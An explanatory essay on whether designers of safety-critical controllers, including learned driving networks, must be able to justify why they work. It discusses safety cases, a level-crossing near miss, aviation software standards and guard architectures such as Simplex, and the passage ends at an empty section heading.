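# Must a designer be able to explain why a safety-critical controller works?

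## What the requirement asks for

A safety-critical controller is a system that decides how a machine acts when a wrong decision can kill or injure people, such as the equipment that lowers the barriers at a level crossing or the software that steers a self-driving car. Engineers have long expected the designer of such a controller to be able to explain why it works, in an argument that other people can check. Machine learning has put that expectation in doubt. A conventional controller follows rules and equations that people wrote, but a learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data, and it may work well even if nobody, including its makers, knows why.

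The expectation got its present name, "justifiable design", from *Certified Control*, a paper on self-driving cars by Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021). They proposed an architecture in which the main controller, which normally decides what the car does, must provide evidence for each action it proposes. This requires that such evidence exist, so their most fundamental assumption is that the design of the main controller "can be justified ...". They write that this would have been uncontroversial before the recent advances in machine learning, because designers could fairly be expected to "explain why their system works". They contrast this with end-to-end learning, in which a single network runs from the sensors to the steering and brakes. They warn that such a network may behave unpredictably in situations that its training data did not cover.

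In the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee asked the developers of critical software for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. The committee called these notions "entirely traditional and uncontroversial" in one sense, but predicted that software practitioners would find the approach radical. An engineer can learn a good deal about a steel beam from a few load tests, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous, but a program that handles one input correctly can fail on a nearly identical one. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Jackson (2009) complained that certifiers still relied mainly on tests and on proof that the developer had followed a prescribed process. In lecture slides, Jackson (2010) described the trouble with failed systems as "no reason for success", meaning that nobody had spelled out the critical properties or argued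 why they held.

The principle was widely accepted well before neural networks arrived, though a lot of software fell short of it. A developer who had skipped the argument for why a conventional program works could write it later, given enough time and money, but it is unclear whether such an argument exists for a learned controller.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The claim is what the case asserts, the evidence is the observations or analyses that support the claim, and the argument is the reason that evidence establishes it. A claim can be simple, such as that a lift's interlock prevents the car from starting to move unless all the landing doors are shut and locked, as *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires.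 Larger claims break down into sub-claims, until each is small enough to test, measure or prove.

Jackson and colleagues describe the result as a chain, with links that concern the software, the sensors and physical surroundings, and the people who use the machine. Each link needs its own justification, and together the links must imply the safety requirement. A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a program meets its specification, but it cannot show how a sensor behaves in the rain, so that part of the case has to rely on inspection by experts.

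In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), the computer scientist John Rushby says the argument must be indefeasible, meaning that nothing can overturn it. Jackson asks for two practical qualities. An outsider should be able to audit the case with much less effort than it took to build (the National Research Council committee suggested a tenth of the cost or less). The case should also be complete enough that the auditor doesn't have to fill any gaps, with every unjustified assumption stated explicitly alongside who is responsible for it.

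A level crossing is a good example because the machinery is simple and the stakes are high. At an automatic half-barrier crossing, the approaching train triggers the lights and barriers, and safety depends on the controller that operates them. Someone who finds the crossing blocked can telephone the signaller, but the trade magazine Rail Engineer points out that by then the train may be only 27 seconds away, with no means of stopping it.

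A "predictor" controls the level crossing at Norwich Road, on the line from Norwich to Sheringham in eastern England. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Near miss between a passenger train and cars at Norwich Road* (2020), the device feeds a low-voltage signal into one rail, and the signal returns along the other rail through a connection 1,610 metres away. When a train enters this stretch, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and shorten the circuit. The predictor uses the changing signal to calculate the train's speed and distance, and starts to close the crossing when the train is a set time away.

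The top claim in a safety case for this kind of crossing might be that whenever a train passes, the barriers are down, and they came down early enough for any driver who obeys the lights to be clear of the track. Four sub-claims would support it.

1. The predictor registers every approaching train in time. The evidence would be a calculation and some test runs. At the line's top speed of 55 mph a train needs about 65 seconds to cover 1,610 metres, which is ample, and engineers can run each type of train over the line to confirm that the signal responds.
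2. The barriers reach the road before the train reaches the crossing. Here the evidence is timing. In the legal *Conditions and requirements to be complied with by the railway undertaking* for an automatic crossing in Northern Ireland, amber lights show for about 3 seconds, the barriers start to fall 4 to 6 seconds after that, and they take another 6 to 10 seconds to come down. The slowest permitted sequence therefore lasts about 19 seconds. The train may not arrive until at least 27 seconds after the first amber light, so road users have 8 seconds in hand.
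3. The barriers stay down until the train has gone by. Analysis of the circuit supports this one, along with a timer that keeps the crossing closed if the predictor briefly loses the train. At Norwich Road the timer ran for 16 seconds.
4. A power cut leaves the crossing closed. In the Northern Irish conditions the barriers must then fall under their own weight, which a tester can confirm by switching off the supply.

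If all four sub-claims hold, the top claim follows, provided that drivers obey the lights and every train's wheels keep good electrical contact with the rails. Sub-claims 1 and 3 can't be relied on without that contact, and testing the electronics cannot establish it, because it depends on the wheels, the rails and the weather.

On the evening of 24 November 2019, the predictor detected a train to Sheringham when it was 66 seconds from the crossing, and the barriers came down as they should. When the train was 515 metres and 28 seconds away, the predictor stopped detecting its approach. The timer ran out 16 seconds later and the barriers rose. Two cars drove across, as they were entitled to do, and the train missed the second car by less than half a second. Network Rail, which owns the line, sent a team that evening to look for a fault, and the team found the crossing "working as designed".

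The Rail Accident Investigation Branch traced the loss of contact to a film that was very probably crushed leaves. The train that cleans the rails did not run at weekends, and new trains had just replaced almost all the old ones on the line. The new, unworn wheels all ran on a strip of rail about 4 millimetres wide, while the worn wheels of an older train that the investigators measured would have covered about 16, so the traffic no longer scrubbed the film away. Although nobody had changed the crossing, the purchase of new trains had weakened a premise of its safety argument. A written case would at least have recorded that premise, so that someone could reread it when the trains changed.

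Jackson gives an aviation example of the same weakness. An Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 had an interlock to stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air. The software allowed reverse thrust only when signals showed that the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, its wheels did not turn, and it overran. Jackson argues that if the designers had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground, somebody might have looked harder at the assumption that turning wheels and being on the ground are equivalent.

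### Three meanings of "explain why it works"

People who ask for an explanation of a controller can want different things, and much of the argument about learned controllers goes wrong because it confuses them. They may want the design rationale, which is the designer's account of why the chosen design meets its safety requirements. They may want the mechanism, which is how the controller's internal parts produce its output. Or they may want an explanation of one decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment.

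Jackson and colleagues' requirement concerns the design rationale. Explanations of the mechanism and of individual decisions can help a designer build this rationale, but a designer can have both and still lack it, as Norwich Road shows.

Engineers in that case understood the mechanism and knew how the signal, the timer and the barrier motors fitted together. The investigators could explain the decision almost as well, and reconstructed to the second why the barriers rose. They could not tell whether the predictor had lost the train altogether or had registered it as standing still or moving away, because later trains had overwritten the data. However, nobody could give a reason for the 16 seconds.

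A design rationale would have had to explain why 16 seconds was long enough. The closing sequence that evening began 66 seconds before the train was due, so if the track circuit had lost the train straight afterwards, only a timer of more than a minute would have kept the road closed. For the loss that did occur, 28 seconds would have been enough. The device accepted any value from 4 to 99 seconds, and 16 was the manufacturer's default. Network Rail could give the investigators no details of how the setting was chosen. On a later project, between Bedford and Bletchley, engineers began with the same 16 seconds but changed it to 99 during checks before the crossings opened, because the signalling standard called for 120 and 99 was the device's maximum. It is unknown whether anyone then looked again at Norwich Road. After the near miss, Network Rail set every such timer in the country to 99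 seconds and added switches on the track that passing wheels operate directly.

The original designers may have had their reasons. The investigators think it likely, for instance, that they saw no need to back up the track circuit because the predictor worked from small changes in a signal, whereas older equipment depended on a relay being on or off. But a reason known only to the designers does not meet the requirement, because no one else can check it. Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, called the installation "a poor piece of engineering" and said that only luck had prevented something worse before the near miss. His statement accompanied the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Near miss at Norwich Road level crossing, 24 November 2019* (2020).

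The terms used in AI regulation tend to leave out the design rationale. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) takes two definitions from standards bodies. "Explainability" means that an AI system can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand, which comes close to an account of a decision. "Interpretability" means that people can assign meanings to a system's elements or features, which is closer to mechanism. The Forum also recommends that designers build AI systems so as to explain how specific decisions follow from specific inputs. A car could satisfy all of this even if its designer had no argument that it is safe.

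### What training leaves behind

Most of the engineering effort in self-driving cars has gone into modular systems, which split the driving task into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into objects, lanes and distances. Planning picks a path, and control works the steering, accelerator and brakes to follow it. Within perception alone, *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey, lists separate models for detecting signs and cars, marking out lanes, estimating motion and tracking other traffic. End-to-end driving replaces these stages with one system that maps sensor input, such as a front-facing camera image, directly to a driving action, such as a steering angle.

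The standard example comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that takes the image from a single camera behind the windscreen and returns one number, the steering command. The command is 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius in metres. This keeps it finite on a straight road, where r is infinite and 1/r is zero. The network computes a new command 30 times a second.

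To train it, the team recorded people driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours. They kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in lane, sampled those at ten frames a second, and paired each image with the driver's steering at that moment. A car trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road, because the data contains no examples of recovering from a mistake. So the team added images shifted and rotated to look as though the car had strayed, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds.

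A network of this kind is a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies the brightness values of the image by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them to the next layer and repeats. NVIDIA's had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable numbers. Before training, the weights carry no information about driving and the output is useless. Training consists of making the average error small:

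error(w) = (1/N) × Σ (network's command for image i, given weights w − desired command for image i)²

N is the number of images, and the sum is over all of them. A procedure called back-propagation calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this until the error no longer falls by a useful amount.

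Suppose an auditor points to one of those 250,000 numbers and asks why it has that value. A true answer is that the value, together with all the others, made the network's steering resemble human steering on the recorded roads. The same answer applies to every weight. It is based on the recordings, not on lanes, kerbs or stopping distances, and it gives no reason to expect good steering on a road unlike those recorded. The timer at Norwich Road had no recorded justification either, but an engineer could use a timetable to work out what it should have been, and nobody can do that for a weight.

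End-to-end training also leaves a designer without separate components to make sub-claims about. In a modular car, the designer can claim that "perception reports every vehicle within 80 metres" and that "given a correct report, the planner leaves enough room to stop", then look for evidence for each. Bojarski and colleagues intended their early layers to pick out features of the road and their later ones to steer, but they concede that end-to-end training leaves no clean break between the two. They consider this a strength, because people choose intermediate steps like lane detection partly for ease of interpretation, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. Someone writing a safety case, however, must support the top claim with evidence about the network as a whole.

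Even a modular car usually has neural networks in its perception stage, where the designer meets the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Jackson and colleagues observe that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write a short, explicit specification of the correct output for every input. Without a specification, nobody can prove that the network meets it. One intermediate design, described in the 2017 survey, trains a network to estimate a few quantities that people chose in advance, such as the distance to surrounding cars, so the designer can at least make claims about those quantities.

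NVIDIA's team could offer the network's performance as evidence. On a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of a divided highway without anyone taking over. The team included finding ways to verify the network's robustness among the work still to do.

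A year later they could also explain individual decisions. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the steering. The highlights fell on lane markings, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge. To check them, the researchers moved only the highlighted regions sideways in 200 test images. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, while moving only the background had far less effect. This is good evidence of what the network responded to in those images, but it doesn't show that the network will respond correctly to the next one, so the design rationale is still missing.

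By 2026, end-to-end driving is well established in the industry. Tesla moved the city-street part of its driver-assistance software to an end-to-end network in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its driving system on the same principle. But the approach has not displaced the alternative. In 2025, the International Transport Forum still described the AI in automated vehicles as a combination of components for perceiving, planning and controlling.

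Engineers and regulators have responded to the conflict in four ways. Some would keep the requirement unchanged and bar any controller that its designer cannot justify from making decisions that lives depend on. Others would require a full explanation only for a guard, a small component that checks the main controller's proposed actions and can block or replace them. A third group leaves the network unexplained and justifies how its makers trained and tested it. A fourth would rely on a record of safe operation, arguing that enough miles without serious harm can substitute for an explanation.

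## The case for requiring designers to explain why a controller works

The strictest response to a controller that works for no known reason is to keep it away from any decision on which lives depend. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the principle behind this response, which is that engineers must have "near-complete understanding" of how a critical system works, what its hazards are, how the design removes or reduces them, and how to be sure that the developers did all this correctly.

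Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose followers try to build confidence in the trained component itself through how they develop, analyse and test it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider near-complete understanding of a trained network infeasible. They don't rule out using one, but they conclude that the safety of the whole system should depend on it as little as possible, with simpler components checking what it does. If no simpler component can do the checking, their principle rules out using the network.

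The requirement also covers only the critical parts of a system, so it is narrower than it sounds. A designer is supposed to separate the parts that prevent harm from the rest, keep those critical parts small, and protect them from faults elsewhere. Nobody has to understand an airliner's film library the way they understand its flight controls, provided the library can't interfere with the controls.

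### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The designer begins with requirements, which describe the effects that the controller must have on the world, and argues that meeting them would make the system safe. A specification then describes how the controller will behave, and programmers implement it. At that point Bloomfield and Rushby give the designer three things to show, which they take from a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States:

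- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that does not derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

Suppose a hot-water boiler has a safety cut-out (the figures here are invented). The requirement is that the water never exceeds 110 °C. The designer specifies that the controller must shut the gas valve within one second whenever the temperature sensor reads 95 °C or more.

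To show intent, the designer adds up everything that could let the water get hotter than 95 °C. The sensor may read 2 degrees low. It may also lag ten seconds behind the water, and in that time the burner can add another 2 degrees, at no more than 0.2 degrees a second. The last second of burning adds 0.2 degrees, and heat stored in the metal adds at most 3. The water therefore reaches at most 102.2 °C, so the specification meets the requirement with nearly 8 degrees to spare.

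Correctness is easier to establish because the program compares one number with another and keeps no memory of earlier readings. If the sensor can deliver 1,024 different values, a tester can feed in each one and check the signal to the valve.

Innocuity concerns the parts of a system that its requirements don't call for. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a program that needs only the trigonometric functions but comes with a whole mathematical library. In the boiler, the software that reads the sensor might include a recalibration routine that no requirement calls for. If something triggered it by accident, the controller might read 80 when the water was at 100. The designer has to either delete the routine or show that nothing can trigger it.

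These demonstrations do not guarantee that the boiler is safe. The argument for intent relies on five physical figures, one of which changes if a heating engineer fits a larger burner. The test of 1,024 readings covers the program but not a sticking valve. However, the designer knows what each demonstration leaves out and what other measures must cover. The failure at the Norwich Road level crossing was one of intent, because the equipment operated as set but the timer was set too short.

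### The same checks on a trained network

NVIDIA's steering network can be examined in the same way as the boiler controller. The requirement that the car stay in its lane and hit nothing is easy to state, at least roughly. To show intent, the designer needs a specification that gives the acceptable steering commands for any camera image. NVIDIA's team had only examples, in the form of recorded human driving, and no list of examples is complete with respect to a requirement that covers every road the car might meet.

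In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, who works on software assurance at NASA, calls what is missing here an "actionable specification", a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to build and test against. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier for pictures of birds. Its makers may have many gigabytes of examples, but how would they specify a hummingbird? Safety-critical systems face the same problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered adoption of an international technical report, notes that when the goal is to detect all pedestrians on the road, it is hard to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair.

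Engineers can use ordinary methods to verify that the code does the network's multiplications and additions correctly. This shows that the computer evaluates the network faithfully, but not that the network's answers are right.

Innocuity concerned one stray routine in the boiler, but it concerns every weight in the network, because none of them derives from a requirement. The designer would therefore have to show that nothing the network learned in training can do harm. NVIDIA's network steered partly by the grass at the roadside, which is sensible where grass marks the edge, but less obviously so on a track with grass growing down the middle.

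Researchers have found a few properties of networks that they can state exactly. The best known is local robustness, which Goodloe defines for a network N that classifies images and a particular image x₀:

for every image x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

Robustness requires that changing an image by no more than a small amount δ does not change its label. Software tools can check this specification on small networks, but a network that labels every picture a hummingbird also satisfies it. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the ultimate goal is assurance that the network perceives the world accurately, rather than robustness itself.

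Some trained components can be specified. Goodloe gives the example of systems that warn pilots of a collision and tell them how to manoeuvre. Engineers know how to build these conventionally, so they can also write down what a trained version must do. Some standards for equipment that detects people also define the task narrowly enough to specify, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. The strict view is therefore compatible with using training to produce a program, as long as the designers know what the program should do.

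### What an explanation is good for

The usual reason for not relying on tests alone, however well a network performs, is that the failures that matter are too rare for any feasible amount of testing to rule out. An argument from the structure of a design can cover cases that nobody has tested. Jackson and colleagues compare it with the way engineers gain confidence in a new skyscraper. Each design is unique, and engineers learn little from a test that leaves the building standing, so they rely on analysis of its stability under the forces they anticipate. On a smaller scale, the boiler argument covers every sequence of temperatures consistent with the five figures, including sequences that no boiler has gone through. Jackson and colleagues admit that an argument of this kind lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, and that confidence in it depends on how far it convinces experts.

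By contrast, a badly wrong model can still score well on data. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) illustrates this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places, and the same best-fitting straight line. The line suits the first set, where the points scatter around it. In the second the points follow a curve, in the third a single outlier pulls the line away from the other points, and in the fourth one distant point determines the slope. Anyone who saw only the statistics would trust all four lines equally. The average error that NVIDIA's team minimised is also a statistic, and a network has too many dimensions for anyone to check the fit by plotting the points.

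An explanation also lets people know which assumptions to monitor once the machine is in use. The boiler's owner knows that a new burner requires a new calculation. A trained network also depends on an assumption, that the world will keep resembling the training data. Braband and Schäbe therefore want every copy of a trained system to operate in an environment similar to the one it learned from. But nobody can say in which respects the two environments must be similar. If a new style of road marking appeared, the designers would have to test the network to find out whether it was affected.

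An explanation also makes testing more effective. Statistical testing doesn't depend on how the product works, which is why people trust it for medicines. But Jackson and colleagues call this independence its greatest weakness as well, because the tester has no reason to concentrate on the weakest points of the design. A tester who has read the boiler argument will check the sensor's lag first, because that figure is the most likely to drift.

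Suppose that a reviewer does this and objects that limescale could slow the sensor until it lags a full minute behind the water. The lag then contributes 12 degrees instead of 2, the peak rises to 112.2 °C, and the argument fails. The designer must change something or show that limescale can't build up that far. Rushby considers such challenges the best remedy for the main complaint about safety cases, which is that the people who write them look for evidence that they are right. He wants reviewers with different points of view to look for anything that would overturn a step, and he wants the challenges and replies kept with the case. A critic of a trained network can point to an image it gets wrong, but if its makers retrain it until it gets that image right, neither side has learned much about the other images.

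The last reason is that an explanation lets people divide responsibility among the makers of a system's parts. The burner's manufacturer answers for the heating rate and the sensor's manufacturer for the lag, and both know beforehand that somebody is relying on their figures. The usual argument from responsibility omits this division and is the weakest of the reasons, because people can hold a maker responsible without any explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the Code of Hammurabi, nearly 4,000 years old, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner.

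### An expectation older than deep learning

Philosophers and computer scientists were asking for intelligible AI programs decades before deep learning. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several of their statements. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms working but not enough to stop them. She wanted programs to be "intelligible and explicit", so that their workings were not buried in the code.

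Boden was writing about programs that people wrote by hand. So was David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. Parnas complained that AI developers added a new rule whenever the old ones didn't handle a case, and ended up with a program whose behaviour they understood poorly and could hardly predict. The expert systems of the 1980s had this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that each rule could be reasonable while the rules together contradicted one another or left gaps.

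Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of rule-based AI were negligible compared with those of software that used a neural net, because people could test such software on many cases and still never know exactly how it worked. John Fox had argued in 1993 that many branches of engineering had moved beyond purely empirical testing because they had strong theories of design, which let engineers predict how a system would fail before they built it. In 2000 Fox and Subrata Das proposed the same standard for AI, writing that designers should ask not only whether systems worked but also "do they work for good reasons?"

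In October 2000, Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* advised safety engineers whose customers wanted AI in a safety-critical product immediately. They should first try to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer refused, they should isolate the AI behind conventional interlocks. If that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project, and cite their professional code of practice if the customer sued. The last step came from an email debate in which the safety specialist Peter Ladkin argued that an engineer has no duty to accept a contract for something impossible, but does have a duty to say that it is impossible. This is one of the purest statements of the strict view, and it predates the deep-learning boom by more than a decade.

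The older writers tended to assume that rules people wrote would be easier to understand than anything a machine learned. MIRI doubts that this holds at larger scales. A program with 200 logical rules may be more transparent than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but with 100,000 rules or nodes it is unclear which is more transparent, since a person can at least query the network about what it "believes". Parnas's complaint also casts doubt on the assumption. A fair requirement has to apply to any controller that nobody can justify, including one that people wrote by hand.

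### How the standards wrote it in

Regulated industries turned the expectation into documentation requirements. In civil aviation the main document is DO-178C, the guidelines for assuring the software on aircraft. Developers must be able to trace each stage of their work back to the requirements and the safety analyses, so that an auditor can ask what any piece of code is for. Rushby counts 71 objectives that the most critical software must satisfy, 33 of them checked by people independent of the developers. Software whose failure would have only minor consequences must satisfy 26.

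The testing rules serve the same purpose. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. If some code never ran, either somebody forgot a test or the code doesn't correspond to any requirement, in which case it may not be harmless. For the most critical software, engineers measure modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must make every decision in the program come out both true and false, and must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the boiler program shuts the valve if the reading is 95 or more or if the sensor reports a fault. Three tests are enough: one with neither condition, one with only the high reading, and one with only the fault.

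This process can be run on a trained network, but it produces nothing useful. The program that evaluates a network contains very little branching, so a few tests cover it. Some researchers instead measure whether the tests activate every neuron, but Goodloe finds this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Without an actionable specification, testers cannot show that the system performs its intended function or that it does nothing unintended.

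Aviation also poses a problem for the strict view, because the industry that insists most firmly on justified software trusts its own development process largely because it has worked. Rushby reported in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, though some had involved flawed specifications, which separate guidelines cover. Yet he conceded that no one understands well why the DO-178C guidelines for software development are effective. Committees chose the objectives in meetings and by revising earlier versions, and left no rationale. Rushby started constructing the missing principles, partly because aircraft and programming methods were changing and the good record might not continue under the new conditions.

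Jackson and colleagues note that the UK requires a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. They cite a Ministry of Defence standard for defence systems, but nuclear operators have this duty under the conditions of their site licences. An operator must explain why the plant is safe and persuade the regulator; following a list of approved techniques is not enough. Nuclear engineers wanted test evidence as well as an argument. According to Rushby, they put early protection systems through extensive random testing, typically to show that fewer than one demand in a thousand would end in failure.

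IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the standard with the widest reach. It covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general and has offshoots for railways, cars, machinery and process plants. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows up to one in 100 million hours. For each level, the standard also grades software techniques by how strongly it recommends them.

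The standard's list of techniques includes artificial intelligence for fault correction. The 2010 edition marks it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the edition neither recommends it nor advises against it at level 1. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the entry concerns only AI that repairs a control system after a fault, which would make the system unpredictable, and so is not a near-ban on AI in general. The standard does not mention neural networks that do the controlling from the start.

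Their reading is convincing, and the standard's explanatory notes give it further support that they don't mention. The notes describe AI as a very efficient aid to predicting and correcting faults, because developers might derive its rules directly from the specifications and then check the rules against them. The committee evidently had rule-based programs in mind. It thought well of AI because such rules can be traced to the specifications, and a trained network lacks that traceability.

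So the obstacle for networks is everything else the standard requires. Ladkin, who also took part in the 2000 debate, writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that developers can mostly verify rule-based AI by standard means, but that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings resist analysis. Braband and Schäbe would loosen the requirement by accepting a statistically predictable system and counting its expected errors toward the permitted rate of dangerous failures. They still want the makers to disclose the model to an assessor, who would check that it is correct according to established scientific theory. In 2020 they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

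The 2010 edition is still current in early December 2026, but The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for a third edition. Voting on its general part closed on 13 November, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The new edition will draw the line in a different place, using three classes from the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that close the gap. No such methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into the second and third classes.

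BSI's draft for public comment, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with a further specification written for AI. It excludes Class III software, although developers may still assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs it. If the published text keeps this scope, developers will need to ask whether anyone can say which properties make a component safe and how to demonstrate them, rather than whether the component counts as AI. This is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby ask.

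### Inventing a machine and certifying it

The best-known objection to this requirement comes from the history of technology. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at the main conference on neural networks with a speech that likened machine learning to alchemy, because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as lenses came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. The dates support LeCun. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. If eighteenth-century engineers had waited for the theory, they would have had no engines, and the theory may well never have been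 developed.

Defenders of the requirement can grant every example and answer that LeCun was describing invention, whereas they are talking about certification. People can build a machine and see what it does without an explanation of why it works, but on this view they need one before they expose the public to it. Harper made this distinction in 2000, advising that prototypes of intelligent systems stay well away from the public and that those who use them do so at their own risk. NASA took a similar approach in the early 2000s when it flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks adjusting its controls. According to Ladkin, a pilot was on board and the flights took place over a thinly populated part of the Mojave Desert.

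This answer disposes of LeCun's examples as an argument against certification, but it gets the strict view less than its defenders might hope.

Engineers have often certified designs before they had a full theory of them, but they had partial explanations, enough to identify which quantity mattered and leave a generous margin. In the nineteenth century they made boilers much safer with pressure tests, inspections and thicker plates, long before anyone understood how cracks spread through metal. The Wright brothers had no full theory of lift in 1903, but they had measured the lift of some 200 model wings in a wind tunnel and designed from the results. A requirement to explain why a controller works can accept partial explanations like these. It is harder to give a trained network a similar margin. A thicker plate reliably makes a boiler stronger because metal behaves smoothly, but a tiny change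 to an image can flip a network's answer, and no one knows what change to a network would reliably make it safer.

Invention and certification have also become harder to keep apart. A driving network improves through exposure to real traffic, so its makers want to experiment on public roads. In March 2018 one of Uber's experimental cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. The car was a prototype that nobody had certified as safe. Separating invention from certification protects people only if somebody enforces the separation on public roads.

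The biggest gap in this case is that certification may not require an explanation. Regulators approve medicines on the strength of clinical trials, sometimes with little idea of how the drug works, and few people think them reckless. LeCun's critics have shown that the public is owed some ground for confidence beyond a working machine, but they still have to show that it must be a design rationale and could not be a sufficiently large trial. Their case for that depends on how controllers differ from drugs. A trial can measure a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, but a car's controller has to avoid far rarer failures, and its makers keep changing the software while the trial is running.

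## The case for explaining only a simple guard around the controller

A guard that can overrule a car's driving network is attractive mainly because the car's makers could retrain the network every month without having to show again that the car is safe, since its safety would never depend on the network. On this view, the main controller may be opaque so long as a small guard that people fully understand can always keep the machine out of danger. The designer has to explain the guard and the physical machine, but not the controller.

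Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers often try to make AI safe when they only need to use it safely. Suppose a car has an AI cruise control and a separate, conventional system that brakes if the car gets too close to the one in front. The braking may annoy the passengers, but nobody gets hurt. The AI's mistakes then affect the car's reliability rather than its safety, and designers usually need much less evidence for reliability. The AI can even keep learning on the road, because the safety argument doesn't depend on any assumptions about the AI.

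A guard also has an easier job than a network, which has to produce a good command in every situation. The guard only has to recognise a dangerous situation in time and respond to it. The designer must still show that the guard does this in every situation, but a guard can be simple enough for that. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and it suits any controller that is hard to analyse, including a human. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of an automatic system, containing no machine learning, that pulls a fighter aircraft up when its pilot is about to hit the ground. The paper also describes runtime assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

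### The Simplex architecture

The standard form of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simpler fallback controller can keep the machine safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine and selects which controller runs it. The guard consists of the fallback controller and the decision module.

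The designer starts by describing the machine's state in numbers, such as its position and speed. The safe region contains every state that is within the machine's operating limits and is not itself an accident. But in some of these states, an accident can no longer be avoided. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted distance from the one it is following but is closing too fast to avoid a collision.

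The designer therefore looks for a smaller recovery region, the states from which the fallback can always keep the machine inside the safe region. The decision module does not restrict the main controller within this region, but switches to the fallback at the boundary. Once the fallback has brought the machine well inside the boundary, the main controller can take over again. If it took over right at the boundary, the two might keep swapping control, which can itself make a machine unstable.

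Winther and Fredriksen set out what the safety case must then establish:

- The monitor detects that the machine is leaving its permitted bounds, and transfers control before the machine becomes unsafe.
- The fallback can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

A designer can support all of these without knowing how the AI reaches its decisions.

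### A truck and a wall

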